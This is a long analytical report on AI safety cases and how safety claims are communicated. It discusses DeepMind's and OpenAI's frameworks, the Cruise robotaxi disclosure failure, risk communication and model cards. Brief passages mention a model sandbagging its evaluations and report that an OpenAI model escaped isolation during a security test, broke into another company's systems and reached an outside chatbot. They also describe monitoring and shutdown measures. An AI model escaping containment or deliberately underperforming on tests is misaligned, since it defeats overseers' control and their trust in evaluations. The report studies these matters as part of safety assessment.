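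The reviewers also challenged the first step of the argument, DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind gave "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. As a counterexample, they gave the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which involved no concealment. One faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

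Their other example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls below their threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's main claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. Both cases were accidents, so they are better evidence against this broad claim than against a narrower one about scheming.

A rough calculation shows why the first step matters so much. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that severe harm requires both abilities, and 90 per cent sure for each ability that the model lacks it. If all these doubts are independent, the argument justifies a confidence of:

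0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 89 per cent

Perfect tests of both abilities would raise this figure only to 90 per cent. The doubts about the two abilities are probably linked, since a model that deliberately did badly could mislead both sets of tests. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported claims about the model in use.

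Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. DeepMind may also have had an unpublished hazard analysis. Bloomfield helped create the method the team used, and the reviewers cite his work with Rushby for the view that tests of a black box can't be enough on their own. But anyone can check the published case for a system definition or an expiry condition, so the findings about those don't depend on accepting his views.

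The review took about four person-months, and by the time it appeared in April 2026, DeepMind's four-month period had long passed. A faster review may be possible, because the team noticed many problems on first reading. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing. Two reviewers tried weighing the evidence with the probability measures that Assurance 2.0 recommends. They found the discipline valuable, but the results were not directly useful.

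### OpenAI works towards safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs of the most advanced models. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards OpenAI uses from training to public release.

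OpenAI must review both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
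| Internal use | Employees' everyday work | Training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Use by individuals and organisations | Training to behave as intended, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI needs a safety case for its research, whereas brake makers rarely need one to protect the public from a prototype on a test bench. This became clear in July, when one of OpenAI's models escaped isolation during a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI now accepts that it can't yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm during research.

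Some of the resulting claims resemble ordinary engineering claims. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and engineers can test this much as they test a braking distance. But it also takes time to notice a problem and decide what to do. When a model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. A safety case therefore needs evidence of how reliably and quickly the monitors detect this, as well as the 35-second figure.

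OpenAI has also begun to give outsiders more access than DeepMind's reviewers had. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, and they will have a secure place to work on site. Closer access should help assessors find out which system a claim covers, but it can also make them more dependent on the company they assess. That risk makes the protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication important.

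### Does assurance belong to the model or the application?

Bloomfield and Rushby think regulation should focus on the deployed system and its setting. A specific purpose lets engineers identify the possible harms and work out how dependable the system must be. They also doubt that developers can make a language model dependable through further training, because the model has huge numbers of defects, each rare.

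Suppose a model has a million defects, each of which affects one request in a billion. Together they cause:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1 failure in 1,000 requests

If developers find and remove 1,000 of these defects, the failure rate falls by only 0.1 per cent. A check outside the model might catch many of the failures without anyone finding the defects that caused them.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless think developers can build credible safety cases for general-purpose models. They offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, including patterns for models that keep changing and for tasks with no settled right answer. For such tasks, a developer might argue that the AI is no worse than the people or software it would replace. In the case of the follow-up calls, this would mean comparing the model with nurses. The comparison would be useful evidence only if the nurses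 speak to similar patients and their own rate of missed symptoms is acceptable. Lee and colleagues' worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, which is itself an application with a known purpose.

McDermid and colleagues also want a separate argument for the model. This argument covers the model's capabilities and safeguards and can feed into a larger case for the whole system. A second argument, about the setting, such as a hospital ward, deals with specific hazards, backup measures and human oversight. They admit that connecting the two arguments is still a research problem.

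The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Bloomfield and Rushby also want model makers to give assurance evidence to those responsible for an application. They are right that this evidence cannot show that an extubation product is safe. But a rule that covered only applications would miss flaws that many products share, as well as harm during training, when no product exists. The review of DeepMind's case suggests that a model maker should also specify a system and a setting, even if the setting is its own offices. A maker can reasonably write a safety case for its own use of a model, and give others tested claims about the model to use in their own safety cases.

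### Dividing the work

One way to connect the model maker's evidence to a product is to adapt HAZOP, a hazard analysis method from the chemical industry. Engineers take each intended flow and ask what would happen if it were missing, present when it should not be, too great or of the wrong kind. McDermid and colleagues suggest that model makers could report general ways a model departs from what people intend, and product makers could then work out what those departures would mean in use.

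For the two hospital products, "missing" could mean the model fails to report a caller's chest pain or leaves out a failed breathing test. "The wrong kind" could mean it uses another patient's notes. The model maker can measure how often such mistakes occur in general. The product maker must find out whether they occur at the same rate in the product and add protections, and the hospital must check that its staff can make those protections work.

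Regulators need a similar division. McDermid and colleagues point out that Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency can assess AI that plans a ship's voyage, but has neither the legal powers nor the staff to examine risks outside shipping. They suggest that national AI regulators deal with direct uses of general-purpose models and risks that cross industries, and advise the specialist regulators. Those regulators would report problems that might affect other industries.

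Current duties on model makers cover only part of this. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI defines the framework's scope as catastrophic and "systemic" risk, and it covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harm to one patient because the model overlooked a breathing test would not normally qualify. A hospital that wants to know how often the model overlooks such facts, or wants notice before the model changes, will probably have to secure both through its contract with the product maker. The product maker in turn needs them from the model's maker.

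## Why has explaining safety claims to outsiders become a pressing problem?

A hospital that buys an extubation product relies on claims about a model it cannot inspect, and its doctors and patients usually know even less about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby list three main ways the assurance of AI might go wrong: it may address the wrong risks, use techniques that are too weak, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and other stakeholders. Poor communication can hurt people even when the engineering is good, because someone who misunderstands a correct claim can misuse the system.

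A fairly small group exchanges safety claims about an autopilot. The developer, assessor and regulator have similar training and use the same standards. Pilots learn what they need from manuals and simulators. Passengers hear almost nothing about the autopilot and can reasonably rely on the regulator's approval. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that guidance on human factors typically deals with trained operators, whereas AI also reaches members of the public, who may use it in ways its makers never intended.

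### Who has to act on the claims

| Audience | Decision | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Whether to remove this patient's breathing tube | How often the estimate is wrong for similar patients, and when to ignore it |
| Patient or family | Whether to agree or ask for another opinion | Who decides, what could go wrong and what staff would do about it |
| Hospital buyer | Whether to buy the product, and for which wards | Results from similar hospitals, the staffing it assumes and how updates work |
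| Pedestrian or cyclist | Whether to cross in front of a driverless car | Whether the car has detected her and will wait |
| Fire or ambulance crew | Whether to approach the car or work beneath it | How to immobilise it, and whom to call |
| Insurer | What premium to charge | How often claims arise, what they cost and whether one fault could cause many at once |
| Court | Who was at fault | What the company knew, when it knew it and what it told people |
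| Voters and politicians | Whether to allow the system, and on what terms | Who benefits, who bears the risk and who checks the company's figures |

One figure is rarely enough to answer all these questions. Suppose a product meets the limit suggested earlier, so that at most 3 in 100 patients with a high estimate need a new tube. The buyer can compare that limit with the ward's current rate. The doctor needs to know whether the limit holds for her patient, who has severe lung disease. His family may care more about whether a nurse will be watching him overnight. The insurer may worry that a bad update could lead to claims from fifty hospitals in the same week.

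The problem was especially urgent for rescuers in San Francisco in October 2023, when a woman lay trapped under a driverless taxi. They repeatedly told the operator's remote staff to disable the car and make sure it would not move, according to an inquiry report the company later filed with a regulator (Cruise, 2024). The taxi's crash rate per million miles would not have helped them judge whether the car would stay still.

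People who deploy a system can learn from its full safety case why the system is safe and how to use it, but the case is often too long for them to read. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect evaluators to provide a short summary.

### The same words with different meanings

People can use the same word without noticing that they mean different things by it. The Taiwanese extubation prototype was right for 80 per cent of test patients, which a developer might reasonably call its accuracy. If it predicts that a patient's extubation will fail, and his family is told that the program is 80 per cent accurate, they will probably think the extubation has an 80 per cent chance of failing. In the tests, extubation failed for fewer than a quarter of the patients with that prediction.

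Specialists also misunderstand one another. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem within the US Department of Defense. Safety engineers there talk about hazards and mishaps, security specialists about threats and exploits, and lawyers about compliance with directives. In one example, security testers check a robot for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without checking whether an attacker could make it move dangerously by feeding it altered sensor data.

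In Chinese, one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), argues that this can weaken a safety case. Suppose a carmaker claims that its driverless car is protected against every hazard the company has identified. An attacker could bypass the checks on software updates and install a version that changes how the car detects obstacles. This security threat would defeat the safety claim, but if the documents call it only an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask whether the hazard analysis is complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attacks.

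Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official names, since changing them all at once is unrealistic. The examples are convincing, but Zhao does not measure how often the shared word misleads reviewers, and English speakers still confuse the two ideas despite having a word for each.

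### When confidence is part of the definition

Some definitions make communication part of assurance. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence, which is close to the usual engineering meaning. But they call a system "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in its main claim and have accepted the argument for it. Under this definition, a system could stop being assured because of a scandal, even if neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

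A predictor that doctors refuse to trust will not help patients, however good its safety case is. But if assurance depends partly on stakeholders' confidence, a company could try to make its system "assured" through advertising. Kapusta and colleagues' definition limits this risk to some extent, because it requires stakeholders to accept a structured argument as well as feel confident. However, the developers decide how stakeholders express that confidence, so a regulator would need to check whom the developers consulted.

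The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) also includes communication in assurance, which it describes as providing ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" how trustworthy AI systems are. It estimates that Britain's AI assurance industry was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. The government expects assurance to increase confidence, adoption and economic growth. These aims can conflict with the engineering purpose, because an honest assessor will sometimes find that people trust a product too much, and her report should then reduce their confidence.

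### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan knocked a woman into the path of the Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. According to Cruise's summary, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the inquiry report, adds that the car's program allowed it to go as far as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because it detected what looked like a faulty wheel sensor.

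The first news reports blamed the taxi for the collision and did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its executives began correcting the story. Shortly before 1 a.m. the company issued a statement about the Nissan, but the inquiry found that the people who wrote it did not yet know about the dragging.

At 3.45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision. By 6.28 they had a 45-second video of the woman being dragged. More than 100 employees had heard about it before the company briefed any officials that day, and notes from one preparatory meeting describe it as "the biggest issue". According to Luu's notes, when the chief executive heard about the movement, he suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". He and the head of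 communications then decided not to change the press statement or give journalists the full video.

The table, which combines the inquiry report and Luu's notes, shows what each audience received.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, from 2 October | A clip that ended before the taxi hit the woman | *Forbes* reported it on 6 October |
| Mayor's office, 10.05 a.m. on 3 October | The full video over a poor connection | Nobody raised it |
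| NHTSA, 10.30 a.m. | The full video over a poor connection, then a copy at 1.40 p.m. | Officials saw it in the copy |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol, 11.30 a.m. | The full video over a poor connection, then a copy on 13 October | The DMV said another agency told it |
| City transport agency, police and fire department, 3.30 p.m. | The full video, several times, over a good connection | Officials noticed it and asked |

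Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer any questions. At the NHTSA meeting, the engineer paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. The video had nine panes, and the dragging was visible in only one, so officials might have missed it even with a perfect connection. In safety-case terms, Cruise supplied evidence without a claim and left its audience to work out what it showed.

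The written reports were worse, because a poor connection cannot explain what they left out. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise assigned the reports to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and the lawyer and communications director responsible for approving his first report did not add it. Before filing the ten-day update, he asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal thought this meant there was no news about the incident either, and reported that there were no updates.

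On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. That day Cruise told the public that it had proactively shared information with regulators, "including the full video". It also said that simulations showed one of its cars would have avoided the pedestrian in the Nissan's place. That may well be true, but it did not address whether a Cruise car would detect a person underneath it.

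### The inquiry and the penalties

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead.

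The report was detailed and often harsh, but Cruise and GM paid for it, and the lawyers interviewed no regulators. SFist (2024) reports that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services, declined the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation and relied on the company's report.

The outcome in court looks less favourable to Cruise. Prosecutors announced in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because Cruise's summary of the inquiry applies the finding about intent to the spoken briefings, whereas the charge concerned the written report. Still, anyone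 who had read only the inquiry's conclusion would have judged Cruise too kindly.

- **CPUC:** $112,500, the maximum, for 15 days of withheld information at $7,500 a day (Claims Journal). Cruise had offered $75,000, and a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked it to explain why it should not pay the higher sum.
- **NHTSA:** a civil penalty of $1.5 million under a settlement in which Cruise also amended four crash reports (NHTSA). Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that the company had to submit regular reports and meet the agency every quarter.
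- **Federal prosecutors:** a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of supervision, during which they could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist. Losing the permit and the trust of officials probably cost the company far more. Cruise recalled its fleet, its chief executive left, and GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

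This communication failure had very little to do with machine learning. Engineers worked out within hours what the car had done, and telling a regulator about it didn't require interpreting a neural network. Boeing failed similarly with conventional software when it removed MCAS from the draft crew manual.

### Legal risk from public claims

Cruise was penalized for what it told regulators or failed to tell them. Its leaders believed they owed journalists less candor, and the inquiry accepted that this might be true in principle. But courts and consumer-protection agencies can also act on what companies tell the public.

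Tesla has faced several disputes over the driver-assistance systems it sells under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. In August 2025 a Florida jury found the company one-third to blame for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's public statements had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers. Tesla later dropped the word "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state.

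The word "autopilot" can mean different things to different audiences. Pilots know that an autopilot needs watching because they have trained with one, but a car buyer may have heard the word only in films.

In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission began using its existing powers over unfair or deceptive practices to examine AI companies. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not show that either company misled anyone.

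Legal risk should make companies check their claims more carefully, but it may also make them say less or use language that only lawyers can follow. A promise that a product "may support clinical decisions" is of little use to a hospital. The Cruise case suggests one remedy: regulators could specify what a company must report, so that leaving it out is also an offence.

### How much of the problem is new?

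Most of the reasons people give for thinking that AI has created a new communication problem also apply to older technologies. Untrained people have long driven cars and taken medicines at home. People who live near a nuclear power station bear a risk they may never have chosen, as do pedestrians near ordinary traffic. Claims about vaccine side effects are as statistical as claims about an extubation predictor.

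The public has also taken part in decisions about design and safety before. The inquiry into Britain's proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985, and its report led the HSE to publish limits on tolerable risk. In the United States, AIDS activists won places on committees that planned drug trials. Patients who help to design an extubation predictor will need to understand its safety claims, just as these earlier participants needed to understand the safety claims put to them.

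The scale of AI is a somewhat better reason. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a system spreads them widely. A program that advises on 10 million patients a year and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 harms 100 people a year. The same arithmetic applies to a vaccine, but a vaccine's formula normally stays the same until a regulator approves a change, whereas a software company can replace every copy of a program within weeks. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 changed how its taxis behaved around school buses, so a parent who relied in September on an explanation that was accurate in July could have been misled.

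The most persuasive reason is the lack of a settled standard. Passengers do not need to understand a fault tree, because they can rely on an approval with a long record, and patients can do much the same with a licensed medicine. The maker of an extubation predictor has no agreed failure rate to point to, so it has to explain and defend its own threshold. Explanation should become less pressing as regulators and standards bodies decide what they will accept.

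### What earlier industries learned

When the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The two lay groups did not expect nuclear power to kill many people in an average year. They were thinking about the possibility of a catastrophe, the lack of control and the fear of radiation. Nuclear engineers had at first expected people to accept nuclear power once they knew the figures, but a low average death rate would not have addressed these concerns.

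A true claim can also do harm if people misunderstand it. In October 1995 British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, and pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did, but many women stopped taking the pill. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year.

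Correcting a false belief may not change what people do. In 2014 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine on 1,759 American parents. One message reduced the false belief that the vaccine causes autism, but none of the four made parents more willing to vaccinate, and the parents who most disliked vaccines became less willing after reading that correction. A single experiment about intentions can't show that corrections generally backfire, but this one does show that a developer who tests only whether people understood a message may miss its effect on their decisions.

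Baruch Fischhoff, who worked with Slovic, wrote in 1995 that industries tend to learn these lessons one at a time. They begin by getting the numbers right, then publish and explain them, and only later treat the public as partners. AI companies could save time by starting with the later lessons, but they would still need the numbers, because consulting the public about a product whose failure rate nobody has measured would be worse than publishing a table of good results with little explanation.

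### What the public and doctors believe

Americans remain wary of driverless cars. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and 61 per cent said they would be afraid. Drivers who distrust these vehicles are not necessarily misjudging the evidence. Waymo has a low rate of injury crashes, but the survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and most Americans lived far from any Waymo service.

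Patients have similar doubts about hospitals. In a survey of about 2,000 US adults that Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt published in 2025, 58 per cent had low trust that their health system would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. People who trusted the health system in general had more of this trust, but people who knew more about AI did not have noticeably more. The answers date from 2023, before many patients had encountered such tools, and the survey cannot show what causes trust. Still, the result gives hospitals little reason to think that teaching patients about AI will reassure them.

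The American Medical Association reported in 2025 that 66 per cent of the physicians it surveyed had used some form of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 per cent in 2023. Doctors often use it for paperwork. When the survey asked which regulatory action would do most to increase their trust in AI, 47 per cent chose more oversight. Busy doctors have little time to examine a developer's safety argument and would like someone qualified to do it for them.

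## How should a safety claim be communicated, and can one tell whether it worked?

Doctors who want more oversight of AI, and patients who doubt that their hospital will protect them from it, have to rely on other people's explanations. Kaas and Habli suggest a way to judge these explanations. They take it from Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied how people mean more than they literally say.

### Grice's maxims

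Grice observed that a conversation usually has a purpose that both people accept. His cooperative principle is that each speaker should contribute what the purpose requires at that point. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** say as much as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
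- **Manner:** avoid obscure or ambiguous wording, be brief, and put things in order.

Grice wanted to explain how listeners reach conclusions that nobody has stated. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader assumes the professor is cooperating and could have said more, and concludes that the student is bad at philosophy.

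The same habit lets true statements about safety mislead people. Suppose a company tells a hospital that no customer has ever reported a death linked to its extubation predictor. The buyer assumes the statement is relevant, and so infers that many hospitals have used the product for some time. If the company's only customer installed it last month, the statement is true but the buyer's conclusion is wrong.

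Kaas and Habli consider the maxim of relation perhaps the most important for safety, because what is relevant depends on what the listener already knows. If one developer tells another that a network is safe to use because its AUC is 0.94, the second may need no further explanation. A doctor would need to know what an AUC is and how it relates to harm to her patients, since she cannot tell from the figure how many patients with a high estimate will need a new tube.

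### Three imagined conversations

Kaas and Habli illustrate the maxims with three short, invented conversations about an extubation system. They did not test the conversations on anyone.

In one example, a doctor asks which facts about a patient the system uses. The developer answers that it mainly uses facts doctors would expect, such as how sedated the patient is and how the ventilator is set. Kaas and Habli think this is about the right amount of information. The developer could add that these facts matter most on average across all the training records and may not explain a particular prediction, but Kaas and Habli think adding this risks making the answer less relevant.

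That seems wrong, because the caveat is probably what the doctor most needs to hear. She has to decide about one patient, and if she believes that sedation explains his low estimate, she may reduce his sedation when something else lowered the estimate.

They also write that the developer could have told the doctor that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity. Yet in another conversation, a regulator asks why the system's inputs include these facts. The developer replies that they were in the training data and that their importance is near zero. If both conversations are about the same system, telling the doctor this would have been misleading, because the system does take these facts as inputs.

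An average importance near zero is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a patient's ethnicity changes the estimate by 20 percentage points for 1 patient in 200 and has no effect on the others. The average change is:

20 ÷ 200 = 0.1 percentage points

A developer could honestly call this negligible, although for that one patient it might turn a high estimate into a low one.

The regulator then asks whether a version without these inputs performs differently. The developer admits the company has not trained one, but says there is reason to believe removing the inputs would not reduce bias. Kaas and Habli praise this honesty. The developer's belief is also plausible, because other facts about a patient can reveal ethnicity. The regulator could go on to ask for the failure rate in each ethnic group, which would address her worry about harm more directly. This conversation goes best largely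 because she knows what to ask next and can insist on an answer.

The patient is in a weaker position. He, or a relative speaking for him, asks the doctor how she can be sure the system will correctly predict when he is ready. She replies that there are always risks, that the system only assists her and makes predictions consistent with her own judgement, and that she is confident it will be correct. Kaas and Habli find this answer satisfactory for someone with no medical or technical background.

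The doctor's answer probably does not meet the maxim of quality. The patient benefits from hearing that there are risks and that the doctor decides, but the doctor's confidence in the system needs evidence. Most of the Taiwanese prototype's predictions of failure, for example, were wrong. A doctor who knew this could not honestly say she was confident about its next prediction. The system's agreement with her judgement is also weak evidence, because a system that learns from patients whom doctors judged ready may share the doctors' mistakes. She could have said that she can't be sure, and that this is why she makes the decision herself.

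### Persuasion or calibrated trust?

Grice described conversation between people who share a purpose. A developer and a buyer only partly share one, because the developer gains from the sale even if the product disappoints. The maxims are a reasonable standard for the developer, but a buyer who assumes the developer is meeting it will be easy to mislead.

A bigger problem is that Kaas and Habli's measure of success assumes the safety claim is true. They rate a conversation highly if it persuades the listener, as efficiently as possible, to accept the speaker's justified and true belief that the system is safe. But they also hold that safety claims are fallible, so some will be false, and nobody in the conversation will know which.

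Suppose 100 developers each claim that their product is safe, and 90 are right. The table uses invented figures to compare two styles of explanation.

| | Persuasive | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a buyer accepts a safe product | 95% | 85% |
| Chance that a buyer accepts an unsafe product | 95% | 20% |
| Safe products accepted, of 90 | 85.5 | 76.5 |
| Unsafe products accepted, of 10 | 9.5 | 2 |

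The persuasive style is better on Kaas and Habli's measure because it convinces more buyers of true claims, but it also gets nearly every unsafe product into a hospital. With the candid style, hospitals reject seven or eight of those unsafe products, but they also reject nine more safe ones. Which style is better overall depends on how much harm the unsafe products would do and how much good the safe ones would do.

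Kaas and Habli could reply that the maxim of quality already forbids claims without adequate evidence. That rules out lies and careless boasts, but a developer can also be mistaken, and then the listener's doubts are the remaining protection. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, value arguments because they help people find what to doubt. They cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought this was what made a logical proof valuable, rather than its power to force agreement.

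A better aim is calibrated trust, which means people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. John Lee and Katrina See developed the idea in *Trust in Automation* (2004). Researchers can measure it by giving people cases with known answers and counting how often they follow the system's correct advice and how often they reject its wrong advice.

Telling people the average accuracy is not enough to produce calibrated trust. Suppose a program answers yes or no and is right about 80 patients in 100. A doctor who always follows it will be right about 80. Another doctor hears that the program is 80 per cent accurate, so she follows it for 80 patients chosen at random and does the opposite for the rest. She will be right about:

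(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) × 100 = 68 patients

She matched her trust to the accuracy figure and did worse than the doctor who trusted the program blindly. If a third doctor knows where the program tends to fail, and so rejects half of its wrong answers and only a tenth of its right ones, she is right about 72 + 10 = 82 patients. An explanation therefore helps most if it tells people when to doubt the system. Grice's maxims are still a good checklist for writing an explanation, but counting right and wrong decisions is a better way to find out whether it worked.

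### Summaries, labels and other practical forms

Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short summary of the safety case, which they call a "sentencing statement". For the extubation predictor, it might fit on one page. Evaluators would write that the product is for adults who have passed the breathing test, that doctors must reassess patients daily if their estimates are low, and that the main remaining doubt is whether hurried staff will record a pass just to see the estimate.

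Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators can summarise many cases by listing the standard arguments in them, such as why a kind of test supports a particular claim. Such a list is useful to an engineer who knows those arguments but not to a nurse who doesn't. Whoever writes the summary also decides which doubts to leave out.

A counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, makes it harder to hide doubts. For example, someone could argue that the Taiwanese prototype would make a ward less safe, because most of its low estimates are wrong and each wrong one may keep a patient on the ventilator. Bloomfield and Rushby add that counter-cases can show why people with different values disagree. A hospital that is short of ventilators and a family that dreads a second emergency may judge the same figures differently. But readers may give a weak counter-case as much weight as a strong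 case, and developers have little reason to pay for a strong counter-case.

Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), and they are now common. Their weakness is that developers write their own and can leave out unflattering details. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in a 2024 study. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those they most often left out.

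A device label is an even shorter way to communicate a safety claim. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, using a sepsis model as the example. Like a medicine label, it includes directions and warnings. But giving every customer the same label can mislead when results vary between hospitals, as they did for Epic's updated sepsis model, so a useful label would need local results and a date.

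Public dashboards can stay more current. Waymo's gives crash rates for its cars and for human drivers and explains its methods, so outsiders could examine its choice of baseline. But the company still chooses what to display, and a parent in Austin could not have learned from a low rate of injury crashes that the cars were passing stopped school buses.

Finally, an independent assessor can examine a safety case that the public cannot see and report whether it is sound. Airline passengers rely on this arrangement, which suits people who lack the time or training to judge an argument themselves. They must then trust that the assessor is competent and independent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that British regulators at a workshop on AI said they were short of technical experts and found it hard to recruit people with a background in AI. In the United States, fewer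 than 1 per cent of new PhD graduates in AI join the government. An assessor's report should therefore at least state who paid for it, which version the assessor examined and what the company refused to show.

### What experiments have found

Engineers often say that diagrams make safety arguments easier to understand. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) calls this the key benefit companies get from GSN. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), practitioners said safety cases help people from different disciplines discuss safety.

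These are opinions, and nobody tested what readers had understood. Habli and colleagues point out that even in the worst case, producing safety cases gives engineers the impression that the cases are valuable. Engineers might therefore praise the diagrams even if the diagrams don't help.

The few experiments on these notations mostly concern people who write safety cases. Selviandro (2021), in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, had participants build arguments in GSN and in a new notation, and compared their accuracy and speed. Experienced users found the new notation more intuitive than an existing one, but Selviandro had designed the new notation. Hobbs studied whether the choice of notation affects the structure of the argument. No published experiment seems to test whether doctors, hospital buyers or the public can understand a safety-case diagram.

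The closest evidence comes from a study of security risk diagrams. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave one group diagrams with the risks marked as graphics and another group the same diagrams with the risks written as text. The groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the graphics group took 23 per cent less time per task.

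Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi cite experiments in which master's students understood security risks better from tables than from icon-based diagrams. They then tested 61 professionals with an average of nine years' experience. The professionals also understood tables best, though text labels made the diagrams easier to understand. A company should not assume that a diagram will be clearer than a table.

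Researchers know more about how people understand numbers. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test (*Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, 1998). When the problem used percentages, the doctors got 10 per cent of the answers right. When it used counts of people, they got 46 per cent right. In that form, the Taiwanese results would read like this:

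- Of 1,000 patients, the program predicts failure for 241, and 56 of them fail.
- It predicts success for the other 759, and 17 of them fail.

With counts, a doctor can see at once that most predictions of failure are wrong, which is not clear from "80 per cent accurate". But more than half of the doctors' answers were wrong even with counts, so the better format does not guarantee a correct answer.

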